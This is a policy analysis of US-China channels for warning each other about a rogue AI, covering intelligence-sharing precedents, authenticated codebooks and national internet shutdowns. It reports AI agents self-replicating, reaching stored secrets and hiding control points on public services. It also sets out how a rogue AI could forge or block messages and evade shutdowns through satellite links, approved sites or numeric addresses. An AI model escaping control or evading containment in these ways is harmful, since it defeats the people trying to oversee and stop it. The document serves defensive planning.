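On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials during trade talks in Manhattan. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two sides also held their first AI dialogue during the talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries' leaders approved the channel at their Washington summit a few days later.

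Each government then published its own account, and the wording differs. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a next exchange "in November 2026" and a communication channel "for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a next exchange "by November 2026" and a channel "for SI incidents".

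The difference in names probably comes from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound fake, but it could still cause misunderstandings. An American official might read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems, while a Chinese counterpart expected a call about any AI. The replication experiments at Palisade Research used downloadable models that nobody would call superintelligent. If a model like that went rogue, the American official might not call, even though the Chinese official expected it. A shared list of examples would resolve this better than more argument over the name.

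Neither text explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. By mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents were reportable or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wanted swift notification, but neither government has published a response time.

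Staffing may be the hardest gap to fill. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency, but none is clearly in charge of diplomacy with China on reducing AI risks. Chinese responsibilities are also split among many bodies. If the line rings in one ministry while the people who understand AI work in another, officials will lose time before they begin to check an alert.

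Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the trip, Bessent expected the meeting to advance the dialogue and hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had favored "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called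 for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control.

None of these accounts of the meeting mentions the incident channel. As of December 5, 2026, the governments had agreed to create it, but there was no public sign that anyone was operating it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether the channel would survive a war

As it stands, the channel would probably stop working early in a war between the two countries. It came out of trade talks, which would be among the first to end, and the Treasury, whose secretary proposed it, would be busy with sanctions. The published texts are political understandings, so either government could disconnect the line without breaking a treaty.

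The agreement also depends heavily on good relations between Trump and Xi. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two held hands and briefly hugged, and that Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem while they were both in power. Only three days earlier, Washington had tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) question how long the improvement will last.

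Earlier channels have a mixed record even in peacetime. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take the two countries' military talks on safety at sea as a model and conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China canceled the maritime talks in August 2022 in response to a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in April 2024.

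*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends placing the channel in civilian agencies because political shocks disrupt military contacts more easily, which seems sensible in peacetime. The proposal would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that investigators have traced to a state. In a war, officials would suspect that almost every intrusion was hostile, and each side might wait for the other to use a different channel. The channel's rules should therefore allow a call whenever a government suspects that it has lost control of an AI, even if it can't yet rule out an enemy attack.

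India and Pakistan provide the best evidence that a direct line can survive fighting. Their armies' directors of military operations have a telephone hotline that their headquarters use for routine weekly calls. On May 10, 2025, after four days of air and drone strikes, Pakistan's director called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to a ceasefire starting at 5 p.m. The officers knew whom to call, and each had the authority to agree. But that war was short, and both governments wanted it to end.

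According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Chinese and American militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, separate from the new AI safety channel. The two governments could make the AI channel more likely to work in wartime by agreeing in writing to keep it open, holding regular drills and naming a neutral country to relay messages if it fails. The neutral country's relay staff would need the equipment and contact list in advance.

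### Messages that the AI can read or imitate

Impersonating officials is already easy. In June 2025, somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing of the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers through the messaging app Signal. The State Department described the attempts as not very sophisticated. A rogue AI inside a government's networks could be more convincing, because it could copy real documents and time its call to fit officials' schedules.

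Encryption helps only if the AI can't obtain the keys. OpenAI's agents gained access to stored secrets on the company's systems in July, so a government should assume that a capable intruder will look for keys. The AI might also read a message on an official's computer before the software encrypts it. A safe terminal therefore needs to be a separate machine that has never been connected to an ordinary network.

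The channels compare roughly as follows:

| Channel | Speed | Proof of the sender | Can the sender deny it? | Exposure to a rogue AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting power | Minutes to hours | A known ambassador delivers the text | Partly | Moderate: embassy systems carry it, but the last step is on paper |
| Mediator | Hours, if already in place | The mediator's word | Easily | High if the mediator uses ordinary phones |
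| Red Cross | Hours to days | Known delegates | Partly | Moderate |
| Direct digital line | Seconds to send | Shared keys | With difficulty | High if the AI has reached either end |
| Courier | Half a day or more | The person and the sealed bag | Easily | Very low |
| Shortwave radio with prearranged codes | Seconds | Codes that each side uses once | Fairly easily, since others hear only numbers | The AI may hear or jam it but can't easily forge it |

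Deniability matters because a government may be willing to admit a disaster to its enemy but not to its own public. However, deniability also makes a message easier for the enemy to dismiss.

A courier is the best choice when both sides suspect that their networks are compromised, or when the sender must deliver something bulky, such as a drive full of samples or a supply of new keys. But a courier who takes 12 hours to cross a neutral country is too slow for the first warning, because an AI moving at the pace of the Palisade experiment could move to another machine 12 to 24 times during the journey.

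Prearranged codes can carry the first warning almost instantly. Before a war, the two governments could exchange printed codebooks through a neutral country. One entry might mean "we have lost control of an AI that may be on your networks", and another "we are cutting our international links, and this is not an attack". To send a warning, a government would read a few numbers over shortwave radio. Intelligence agencies have sent instructions to spies this way for decades, and the listener needs only a radio and the codebook.

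The numbers also have to prove who sent them. A simple method works on a pocket calculator. Each page of the book contains two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, for one message only. To send the code *m*, the sender also transmits a check number:

*t* = (*a* × *m* + *b*) mod *p*

Here *p* is a prime number that both sides know, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Suppose *p* is 10,007, the page gives *a* = 3,871 and *b* = 5,226, and the code is 412. The check number is then 8,965. The recipient does the same calculation and accepts the message only if the results match.

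Even if the AI hears the code and the check number, it can't work out *a* and *b*. If it substitutes another code, its chance of guessing the right check number is 1 in 10,007, and a larger prime would lower that chance. It can't replay an old message because both sides have torn out the page. The method proves only that the sender has the book or a copy of it, so an enemy government could still lie, and a thief who photographed the book could send false messages.

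A codebook covers only the situations its writers foresaw. For everything else, the two sides could encrypt free text with random keys, using each key only once. Washington and Moscow did this on their original hotline, which opened in 1963 after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave translators time to work and avoided misunderstandings in conversation. But each government delivered its key tapes through its embassy in the other's capital, so war would have ended the supply. Governments preparing for a rogue AI should store enough keys on both sides to last through a long war.

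The AI might also block messages rather than forge them, and a missing message is harder to notice than a suspicious one. Washington and Moscow handled this by exchanging test messages every hour, day and night. If each message also carries a serial number, a gap in the numbers shows that a message is missing. Operators should try another route if the line goes unexpectedly silent.

A government should send an important warning by two unrelated routes. If there were a 20% chance that the AI controlled each one, and the two risks were independent, the chance that it controlled both would be 4%. The risks would be fairly close to independent for a Swiss envoy and a radio broadcast, but not for two apps on the same government network.

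In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for the US and Chinese governments to make contact routine before they need it. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the article, has also proposed a communication system called CATALINK. Its designers intended it for nuclear crises, when leaders might have only minutes to talk and ordinary networks might have failed.

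CATALINK would consist mainly of small, simple terminals, on which leaders would write and read short messages, and a network of relays. The relays would pass the messages along many routes and radio frequencies, so that they could get through without the internet or the telephone system. Unlike a hotline between two capitals, CATALINK could be used by several governments together. Its hardware and software would be open to inspection, because no government would trust a device from its enemy that it couldn't inspect.

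CATALINK's simplicity would help against a rogue AI. A device that only handles short texts has far fewer flaws to exploit than a phone or an office computer, and experts from both sides could check all of its code. An open design also lets an AI study that code, so the checking would have to be very thorough. CATALINK is still a proposal, and having a terminal would not guarantee that officials reply. Each government would have to put one in an office staffed around the clock and give the staff permission to answer.

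## Sharing intelligence with a rival about a common threat

A government that can contact its enemy still has to decide how much to tell it. A warning about a rogue AI is easy to dismiss without evidence, but convincing evidence may expose the sender's spying or help the enemy fight the war. Intelligence agencies have long faced this choice when they learn of a terrorist plot against an adversary.

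### The American duty to warn

In July 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, issued Intelligence Community Directive 191. It requires any American intelligence agency with "credible and specific information" about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victims or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats to buildings as well as people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). If terrorists threaten a crowd in Moscow or Tehran, an American agency may therefore have to warn the Russian or Iranian government.

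The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amended Complaint* (2019) and the Department of Homeland Security's *Duty to Warn* (2018) outline the main steps:

1. Officers check that the information meets the threshold.
2. A senior officer reviews it and decides whether to warn. A decision not to warn needs a justification under one of the directive's exceptions.
3. The agency works out with others, such as the FBI, how best to pass the warning on.
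4. Staff write a "tearline", a version without the secret details. The name comes from the line on a classified report below which the text is safe to tear off and share.
5. Somebody delivers the warning, anonymously if a source needs protection.
6. The agency keeps a record of what it did.

An agency may stay silent if a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations. It also need not warn people who already know of the threat, or who are in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, which would include enemy soldiers. The directive doesn't clearly apply to a rogue AI that is copying itself through data centers but has not yet threatened anyone's life. To warn an enemy that early, a government would need a separate rule that applies as soon as the AI starts to spread.

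Outsiders can rarely tell whether agencies obey the directive. The Knight Institute sued for records on whether the agencies had warned Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in 2018. American intelligence had reportedly intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him.

Steven Hall, who ran the CIA's Russian operations, writes in *Intelligence Sharing With Russia* (2017) that any shared secret gives the recipient some idea of how the sender obtained it. If only one member of a terrorist cell knew a fact, for example, passing it on could expose him as the source. Officials usually have time to weigh this risk and withhold the revealing parts, but when the intelligence concerns a terrorist threat, people may die while they deliberate, and any detail might help investigators. American agencies therefore often suspend the usual restrictions, even when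 sharing with hostile governments.

### Four warnings and their results

On December 15, 2017, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) announced that it had detained seven suspected members of an Islamic State cell. They had planned to attack St Petersburg the next day, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Helped Russia Foil Terror Plot, Kremlin Thanks Trump* (2017). Two days after the announcement, President Vladimir Putin telephoned President Trump to thank the CIA for the tip. The Kremlin's *Telephone conversation with U.S. President Donald Trump* describes the information as "enough to locate and detain the criminals". RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says CIA Helped Russia Thwart Terrorist Attacks In St. Petersburg* reports that three suspects denied the charges and said somebody had planted the weapons. Putin thanked the United States for another such tip in 2019.

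**Boston, 2011–2013.** In March 2011 Russia's FSB sent the FBI a memo about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living near Boston. The FSB alleged that he had adopted radical Islam and was preparing to join armed groups in southern Russia, but it did not allege a plot in the United States. Inspectors General (2014), the US government's review of the case, found that the memo gave two wrong birth dates and that the FBI's translation spelled his surname differently from American records.

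The FBI interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed the case on June 24. It wrote to the FSB in August and October to ask for more information, but the reviewers found no sign of a reply before the bombing. In September, the FSB sent essentially the same information to the CIA, which passed it on. Tsarnaev was then added to the terrorist watchlist with the wrong dates and the variant spelling, so the new entries did not match the record from the FBI's investigation.

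In January 2012 Tamerlan Tsarnaev flew to Russia, as the FSB had predicted, but the FBI did not reopen the case. On April 15, 2013, he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 200. Russia had withheld details from wiretaps until after the attack, though WBUR (2014) reports that even those details might not have allowed the United States to stop him.

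On January 3, 2024, two Islamic State suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, at a memorial ceremony for General Qassem Soleimani. The United States had privately warned Iran a week earlier, according to CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack that killed over 80* (2024). *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (Jhaveri, Ganzeveld and colleagues, 2024) reports that the intelligence included the location of the attack. Iranian sources denied that Iran had received any warning. RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack* quotes one as saying that "even if" it had, Washington would only have been protecting itself from Iran's response.

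**Crocus City Hall, March 2024.** On March 6, the CIA's Moscow station warned Russian officials of a plot by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). The Washington Post reports that the United States named the Crocus City Hall concert venue as a possible target and mentioned a synagogue. On March 7, the US embassy publicly told Americans to avoid large gatherings in Moscow for 48 hours, and Russia's FSB announced it had stopped an attack on a synagogue.

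A teenager who worked in the Crocus coat check recalled that managers told staff about the threat and that security became stricter, with trained dogs. But no attack came within the 48 hours. On March 19, Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail". Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus. Specialized police reportedly took over an hour to arrive. The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service then complained that the American information had been "too general".

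| Warning | How specific it was | Lead time | Recipient's trust | Use made of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St Petersburg | Enough to find the suspects | Not public; arrests came by the day before the planned attack | High enough to act | Arrests, then public thanks |
| Tsarnaev | Named a person and his travel plans, but not the later plot | About two years | Limited: US officials were wary of Russian tips about Chechens | A three-month inquiry, not reopened when he traveled |
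| Kerman | Reportedly included the location | About a week | Unknown; Iran denies the warning | Unknown |
| Crocus | Named the group and the venue, but got the timing wrong | 16 days | Low at the top, higher among security staff | Some early precautions, which lapsed |

None of these warnings passed between countries at war with each other, although the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia in 2024. Agencies also keep many warnings secret, so the known cases may not be typical. Still, the St Petersburg and Crocus cases suggest that the kind of detail in a warning matters more than the amount. In St Petersburg, the FSB could arrest the suspects and be fairly sure that the danger had passed. In the Crocus case, it knew the place, but would have had to guard it indefinitely. A warning that a rogue AI might soon attack the power grid has the same weakness, so it is better to give engineers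 something they can search for and remove.

The sender should keep repeating the warning for as long as the danger lasts. The Washington Post reported that some American officials speculated the Russians had relaxed because nothing happened within the 48 hours given in the warning. In each message about an AI, the sender should therefore tell the rival when to expect the next one, and that a quiet day doesn't mean the AI has gone.

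A leader may also dismiss a sound warning for political reasons. The embassy's public alert came shortly before Russia's presidential election. In RFE/RL's *What A Missed Terror Warning Says About U.S.-Russian Ties And Putin's Thinking*, the security expert Mark Galeotti suggests that Putin took it as an attempt to frighten voters away from the polls. In a war, the enemy's leader would have even more reason to see a public alert about AI as an attempt to cause panic. The early precautions at Crocus suggest that security staff may take the same information more seriously, so it should also go directly to them.

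### Why governments hold back

The recipient may suspect a trick, and the sender has reason to fear one too. Hall warns that Russia would use an electronic intelligence-sharing channel to break into the other side's networks, and recommends separate databases and transmission methods. In The Daily Beast's *CIA Kept Giving Intel to Russia, Got Nothing Back*, he recalls that Russia sent counterintelligence officers to meetings where the Americans expected counterterrorism experts. Sending such officers can be a warning sign. If the enemy's specialists ask mostly how the sender knows about the AI, and little about how to find it, they are probably trying to identify the sender's sources.

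A rogue AI makes the risk to sources worse, because evidence of it may come from inside the enemy's own computers. Suppose that American spies had secretly broken into an enemy ministry and found a copy there. This message would expose them:

> The AI is running on server 14 of your transport ministry. We saw it start at 03:12 today.

A tearline could say instead:

> Search all government servers for a file with the attached fingerprint. We are confident that at least one copy is active.

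The second message slows the enemy down and is less convincing. In April 1941, Winston Churchill warned Stalin of German troop movements toward the Soviet border. Britain had learned of them by breaking German codes, but Churchill attributed the information to "a trusted agent" to keep the codebreaking secret. Stalin, who suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into the war, ignored this and many other warnings before Germany invaded in June.

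Removing detail can also give the recipient an excuse not to act on a warning. Before the Crocus attack, the United States shared only what it thought necessary, for fear of revealing its sources, according to a New York Times report that Antiwar.com quotes. An agency should therefore weigh how much each detail would help the recipient against how much it would reveal. Sometimes it can get the same fact from a less sensitive source. For example, if a private security company has seen the AI on its own trap computers, the government can share that sighting without mentioning its spies.

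Officials also risk prosecution at home. In wartime, US law allows the death penalty for communicating defense information with intent that it reach the enemy. Russia arrested officers of the FSB's cyber unit for treason in 2016, and leaks to Russian media suggested they were arrested for working with American officials. A court later sentenced one of them to 22 years in prison. The Daily Beast reports that US law also barred the military from cooperating with Russia on counterterrorism through the channel it used to avoid clashes with Russian forces in Syria.

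Company engineers would face further limits. In June 2026 the US government used its export control powers to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, and a month later the more capable one was still open only to approved American users. An engineer who found such a model running in China might need a license to help Chinese engineers study it. A government could prevent much of this hesitation by signing an emergency order in advance that names the officials and companies allowed to share evidence and the kinds of evidence they may share.

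### What a government could share about a rogue AI

A file fingerprint, the safest kind of evidence to share, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, but anyone can calculate the codes of their own files and look for a match. The other kinds of evidence are more useful in some ways and riskier in others:

| Evidence | What the enemy could do with it to stop the AI | What it would reveal or arm |
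| --- | --- | --- |
| **File fingerprints** | Search millions of machines for exact copies | Very little, beyond the fact that the sender has seen the file |
| **Network addresses** the AI uses | Block them, and search old records for contact with them | Where the sender can watch, and which of its own machines are infected and perhaps vulnerable |
| **Behavior patterns**, such as how it breaks in and reacts to removal | Find copies that have changed their files, and avoid removal methods that fail | The sender's detection methods, and security holes that the enemy could exploit |
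| **Affected suppliers**, such as cloud or software companies | Disconnect or repair the shared service | Which suppliers the sender's government or army depends on |
| **Model identity** | Estimate the AI's skill, find out which chips it needs, and ask the right developer for help | A secret program, or an embarrassing failure by a national company |
| **Model weights** | Run a copy in a sealed laboratory to find its weaknesses and test ways of removing it | The full capability of the model, permanently, plus a risk that the copy escapes |

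Fingerprints have two weaknesses. Changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint, so an AI could easily disguise its copies. And if the AI runs on a public model such as Qwen, the fingerprint of its weights will match every ordinary copy of that model. The enemy would then need behavior patterns to tell a rogue copy from a harmless one.

Addresses of machines running the AI are useful only while they are current. In the Palisade experiment, the AI needed as little as half an hour to set up on a new machine, so a list that spends a day in review may be mostly out of date. Each address should be listed with the time the AI was last seen there.

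Both sides may hold lists of infected machines that they don't want to show each other. A technique called private set intersection lets them find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The shared entries would confirm that both sides are tracking the same AI. But a dishonest government could fill its list with guesses to learn what the other side knows, so the rules should limit the length of each list.

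A government should almost never give an enemy the AI's weights. It could instead let the enemy's experts question the model at a laboratory in a neutral country, through a connection that returns only text. The case for secrecy is weaker if the AI is already running in the enemy's data centers, because the enemy may be able to seize the weights there. Even then, sending another copy would add a risk of escape and might give the enemy weights it couldn't otherwise get.

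The sender can share fingerprints and fresh addresses first, then behavior patterns and suppliers once it has repaired its own worst weaknesses. If the model is public, the sender can name it immediately. The sender should watch the addresses it shared, because continued AI activity there would suggest that the enemy is ignoring the warning. If the enemy attacks the named suppliers, it is using the evidence for the war, and the sender should probably go back to sharing only fingerprints.

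### Checking an enemy's warning

The recipient doesn't have to trust the sender if it can check the facts for itself. In 1993, the CIA and the FSB investigated a warning together. A man had walked into an American embassy and said he belonged to a Chechen team planning to kill President Boris Yeltsin. President Clinton had the information passed to Yeltsin immediately. Officers of the two services then traveled undercover to a third country to investigate, and concluded that the man had invented the plot. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a CIA officer in Moscow at the time, tells the story in the Belfer Center's *US and Russian Intelligence Cooperation during the Yeltsin Years*. He credits such successes to professional respect between individuals, "not trust".

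Two countries at war could hardly send out a joint team in the first hours, but they could use an idea from Yevgeny Primakov, then Russia's foreign intelligence chief. Primakov suggested that the two services work separately on the same problem with their own sources and then compare results. The CIA found this too bold. For a rogue AI, a recipient could check a warning in these steps:

1. **Accept data only.** The recipient should take plain text, on paper or on a machine with no network connection. It should never run a program or install a repair that the enemy has supplied.
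2. **Search quietly.** Engineers look for the fingerprints and addresses in existing records, which interrupts nothing and gives little away.
3. **Examine a match.** A file could be a plant, so they check when it arrived, whether it is running and whether it is trying to spread.
4. **Ask others to look.** A neutral country or company searches its own machines for the same evidence.
5. **Test the advice.** Engineers try the recommended removal method on one isolated machine before using it widely.
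6. **Match the response to the proof.** A single match justifies isolating that machine. Disconnecting a data center should require more, unless the AI is spreading too fast to wait.

Even a very suspicious government could change its mind quickly. Suppose it gives the warning a 10% chance of being true. If the warning is true, a search has an 80% chance of finding an active copy. If it is a trick, the chance is only 5%, because the enemy would have had to plant one. Finding a copy should raise the government's estimate that the warning is true to 64%. If a neutral country then finds one too, with the same odds, the estimate rises to about 97%. If the first search finds nothing, it falls to about 2%. The numbers are invented, and the two searches might not be independent, but the example illustrates why a clue the government can search for should persuade it more than any assurance.

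An accurate warning doesn't prove that the sender is innocent, because an enemy that controls the AI would know where its copies are. The recipient can still remove the copies and determine who is responsible later. It should be more suspicious if following the sender's advice would do much more damage than removing the copies requires, or would shut down an air defense network just before an attack.

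### US-Chinese proposals and the objection that sharing helps a competitor

Existing proposals for the United States and China focus on exchanging methods in peacetime. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings at which technical experts share how they test models for dangerous abilities and keep them within safe environments. Its initial list of risks covers cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would share what it chose to, without demanding anything in return. The two governments might also promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent.

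Others want more from the talks. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and stolen models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest constraints on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are premature. They would also keep Chinese access to American models, export controls, and limits on downloadable models off the agenda.

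Their plan would help with a rogue AI mainly by giving experts on both sides a common vocabulary and some experience of each other's methods. They point out that official talks in Geneva in 2024 went badly, in part because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Two such teams would struggle to compare file fingerprints in an emergency. But the plan doesn't settle what either government would hand over once an AI had escaped. The two governments could start by agreeing on a format for fingerprints and addresses, which would reveal no secrets and avoid mismatches like those in Tsarnaev's records.

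Critics object that sharing strengthens a competitor and brings nothing back. Marc Polymeropoulos, who oversaw CIA operations in Europe and Eurasia, told The Daily Beast that the United States got "absolutely nothing in return" for its counterterrorism tips to Russia. Michael DiCianna, writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, wants to end such cooperation. He points out that Russia ignored the Crocus warning and then accused the United States and Britain of involvement in the attack. In AI, a method for keeping a model under control could also help a rival build a more reliable product or weapon.

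The objection is weaker for a rogue AI than for terrorism. The main beneficiaries of the Crocus warning would have been Russians, so American officials could reasonably ask what their own country gained. Removing a rogue AI from the enemy's data centers also protects the country that sent the warning, even if the enemy never acknowledges the help. Polymeropoulos himself thought the tips to Russia were naive but did not believe they had harmed American interests. McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, also accepts that the United States can cooperate with China on AI safety while imposing them.

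This reply justifies sharing only what helps the enemy find and remove copies, not model weights or knowledge of how to build better models. It also assumes that the enemy will use the evidence. Crocus showed that a government may not, even when its own people are in danger.

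## Cutting national networks off from the internet

Once two enemies accept that a rogue AI is on their networks, they can slow it down by cutting the links it spreads through. The usual method is internet isolation, in which a country disconnects its networks from the global internet while some domestic traffic continues. Governments have done this many times, mostly to suppress protests or stop cheating in exams, so there are good measurements of how fast it works and what still gets through.

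### How a country disconnects

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Each one tells its neighbors which addresses it can reach, using a system called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). These announcements, called routes, pass from network to network until a computer in Brazil can find one in Egypt. To disconnect the country, a government orders the companies that run its networks to interfere with this system or with the traffic itself:

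| Method | Effect | What a rogue AI could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing routes | Other networks no longer know how to reach the country | Use satellite links, or any network that kept its routes |
| Blocking name lookups | Computers can't turn a website's name into its numerical address | Connect by numerical address |
| Filtering at gateways | Equipment on the international links inspects traffic and discards some or all of it | Disguise its traffic as something the filter allows |
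| Permitting only listed sites or users | The filter discards everything else | Take over an approved account, or pass messages through an approved site |

Withdrawing routes is quick, but it cuts off hospitals as well as hackers. Filtering can spare selected services, but only if the equipment is already in place. Blocking name lookups would achieve little, because domain names are mainly a convenience for people and an AI could use numerical addresses instead.

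A list of permitted sites also has to be very short. Iran's list in early 2026 included GitHub, where anyone can post files. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept moving their control points among public web services, and an AI could plausibly use a site like GitHub the same way.

A government can disconnect its country quickly if only a few companies link it to foreign networks. In 2012 the monitoring company Renesys counted 61 countries with one or two such companies and 32 with more than 40, including the United States. A 1934 law gives the US president wartime powers over communications, but lawyers dispute whether those powers cover the internet, and officials would have to contact dozens of companies that have their own cables. China filters its international traffic centrally. For 74 minutes on August 20, 2025, its filters disrupted nearly all encrypted web traffic with the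 outside world, and Beijing has never explained why. If the two countries agreed to disconnect together, China could probably do so within hours, while the United States might need days.

### Egypt and Russia

Egypt's government disconnected the country from the internet during the protests of January 2011. Shortly after midnight on January 28, the main providers withdrew their routes one after another within about 20 minutes, and roughly nine-tenths of Egypt's networks became unreachable. Vodafone said Egyptian law required it to obey the authorities' orders. Noor, a provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days, and some Egyptians used old modems to dial providers abroad. Cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt kept working. The providers restored their routes on February 2. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $18 million a day.

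Russia has a much larger network with many more foreign connections. Its 2019 "sovereign internet" law requires operators to install filtering equipment that the state regulator can control remotely, and provides for exercises in running the network without foreign links. The government called the first exercise, in December 2019, a success but published little evidence. In December 2024, another test cut off access to many foreign services in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia for about a day. Control is still uneven. According to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), each Russian provider has carried out the wartime blocks on social media independently, with results that vary by network.

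Since May 2025, Russian authorities have also repeatedly switched off mobile internet across whole regions, saying that Ukrainian drones use it. Activists counted about 2,000 local cuts in July 2025. Card payments and taxi apps failed, and in September the government published a list of sites that would keep working during the cuts. If investigators knew where the infected machines were, a state could cut off only those regions, which would do less harm than a national cut. But the Russian cuts mostly left fixed lines working, which data centers use, so similar cuts would do little to isolate a copy of an AI running in a data center.

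### Iran's three shutdowns

Nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through two gateways, a state telecommunications company and a research institute. Iran has also built a National Information Network meant to keep domestic services running when the foreign links are down.

In June 2025, during a 12-day war with Israel, Iran's government filtered traffic at the country's internet gateways and said it was doing so to deter Israeli cyberattacks. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) report in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that international traffic fell by about 90% and that the shutdown lasted about two weeks. IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, describes a four-day shutdown in *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*. Millions of Iranians kept some access through VPNs, which hide a connection's true destination.

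Iran's next shutdown, on January 8, 2026, was a response to protests. Traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had nearly stopped by 18:45. An estimated 92 million people lost access, according to *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026). The shutdown also disabled the domestic network and the special SIM cards that keep favored users online, which one Iranian monitoring project saw as a sign of haste. A government that had never practiced isolating its networks could easily make the same mistake and disconnect its own emergency response.

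Iran disconnected again on February 28, the day the United States and Israel attacked. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 4% of normal that day and about 1% the next. Access began to return on May 26, nearly seven weeks after the ceasefire. Two days later, traffic had recovered to only about 60% of its level before January, according to data cited by Filterwatch (2026), an Iranian digital rights project. NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours of isolation, according to UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*, and called it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history.

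| Shutdown | Time to take effect | Depth | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt, 2011 | About 20 minutes | About 90% of networks unreachable | 5½ days |
| Iran, June 2025 | In stages, over days | International traffic down about 90% | 4 days to 2 weeks, by different counts |
| Iran, January 2026 | 2¼ hours | Visible machines down 98% | About 10 days near zero, then partial access |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | About a day | Connectivity down about 99% | 86 to 88 days, by different counts |

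Iran's communications minister acknowledged that the last of these caused direct losses of $35.7 million a day, and independent economists put the total at $70 to $80 million a day including indirect damage, according to the Iranian American group NIAC. Over 88 days, that comes to about $3.1 billion in direct losses, or $6 to $7 billion in all.

Even this shutdown did not cut everyone off. Selected people kept full access through "white" SIM cards, and selected institutions kept it through their own connections (Filterwatch, *Wartime Digital Isolation Irans Strategic Internet Shutdown*, 2026). Activists had also smuggled in about 50,000 Starlink satellite internet terminals since 2022. In January, the government jammed them so heavily that some areas lost up to 80% of the data sent, but terminals elsewhere worked well. In September, a deputy minister said that if Starlink became widespread,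 Iran would have to cut off the electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut off the internet (Digital Impact Lab, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, 2026).

### RAND's analysis of a global shutdown

A government needs only authority over its own territory to cut its national network off from the internet. Vermeer, writing for RAND, examined whether the United States could shut down the entire internet to stop a rogue AI, and found serious obstacles to each of three methods.

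**Withdrawing routes worldwide.** A worldwide cutoff would require nearly all of the large backbone companies that connect the world's networks to withdraw their routes at the same time. No published list of these companies exists, and most are probably outside the United States. Automatic monitoring systems might also reverse the change, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

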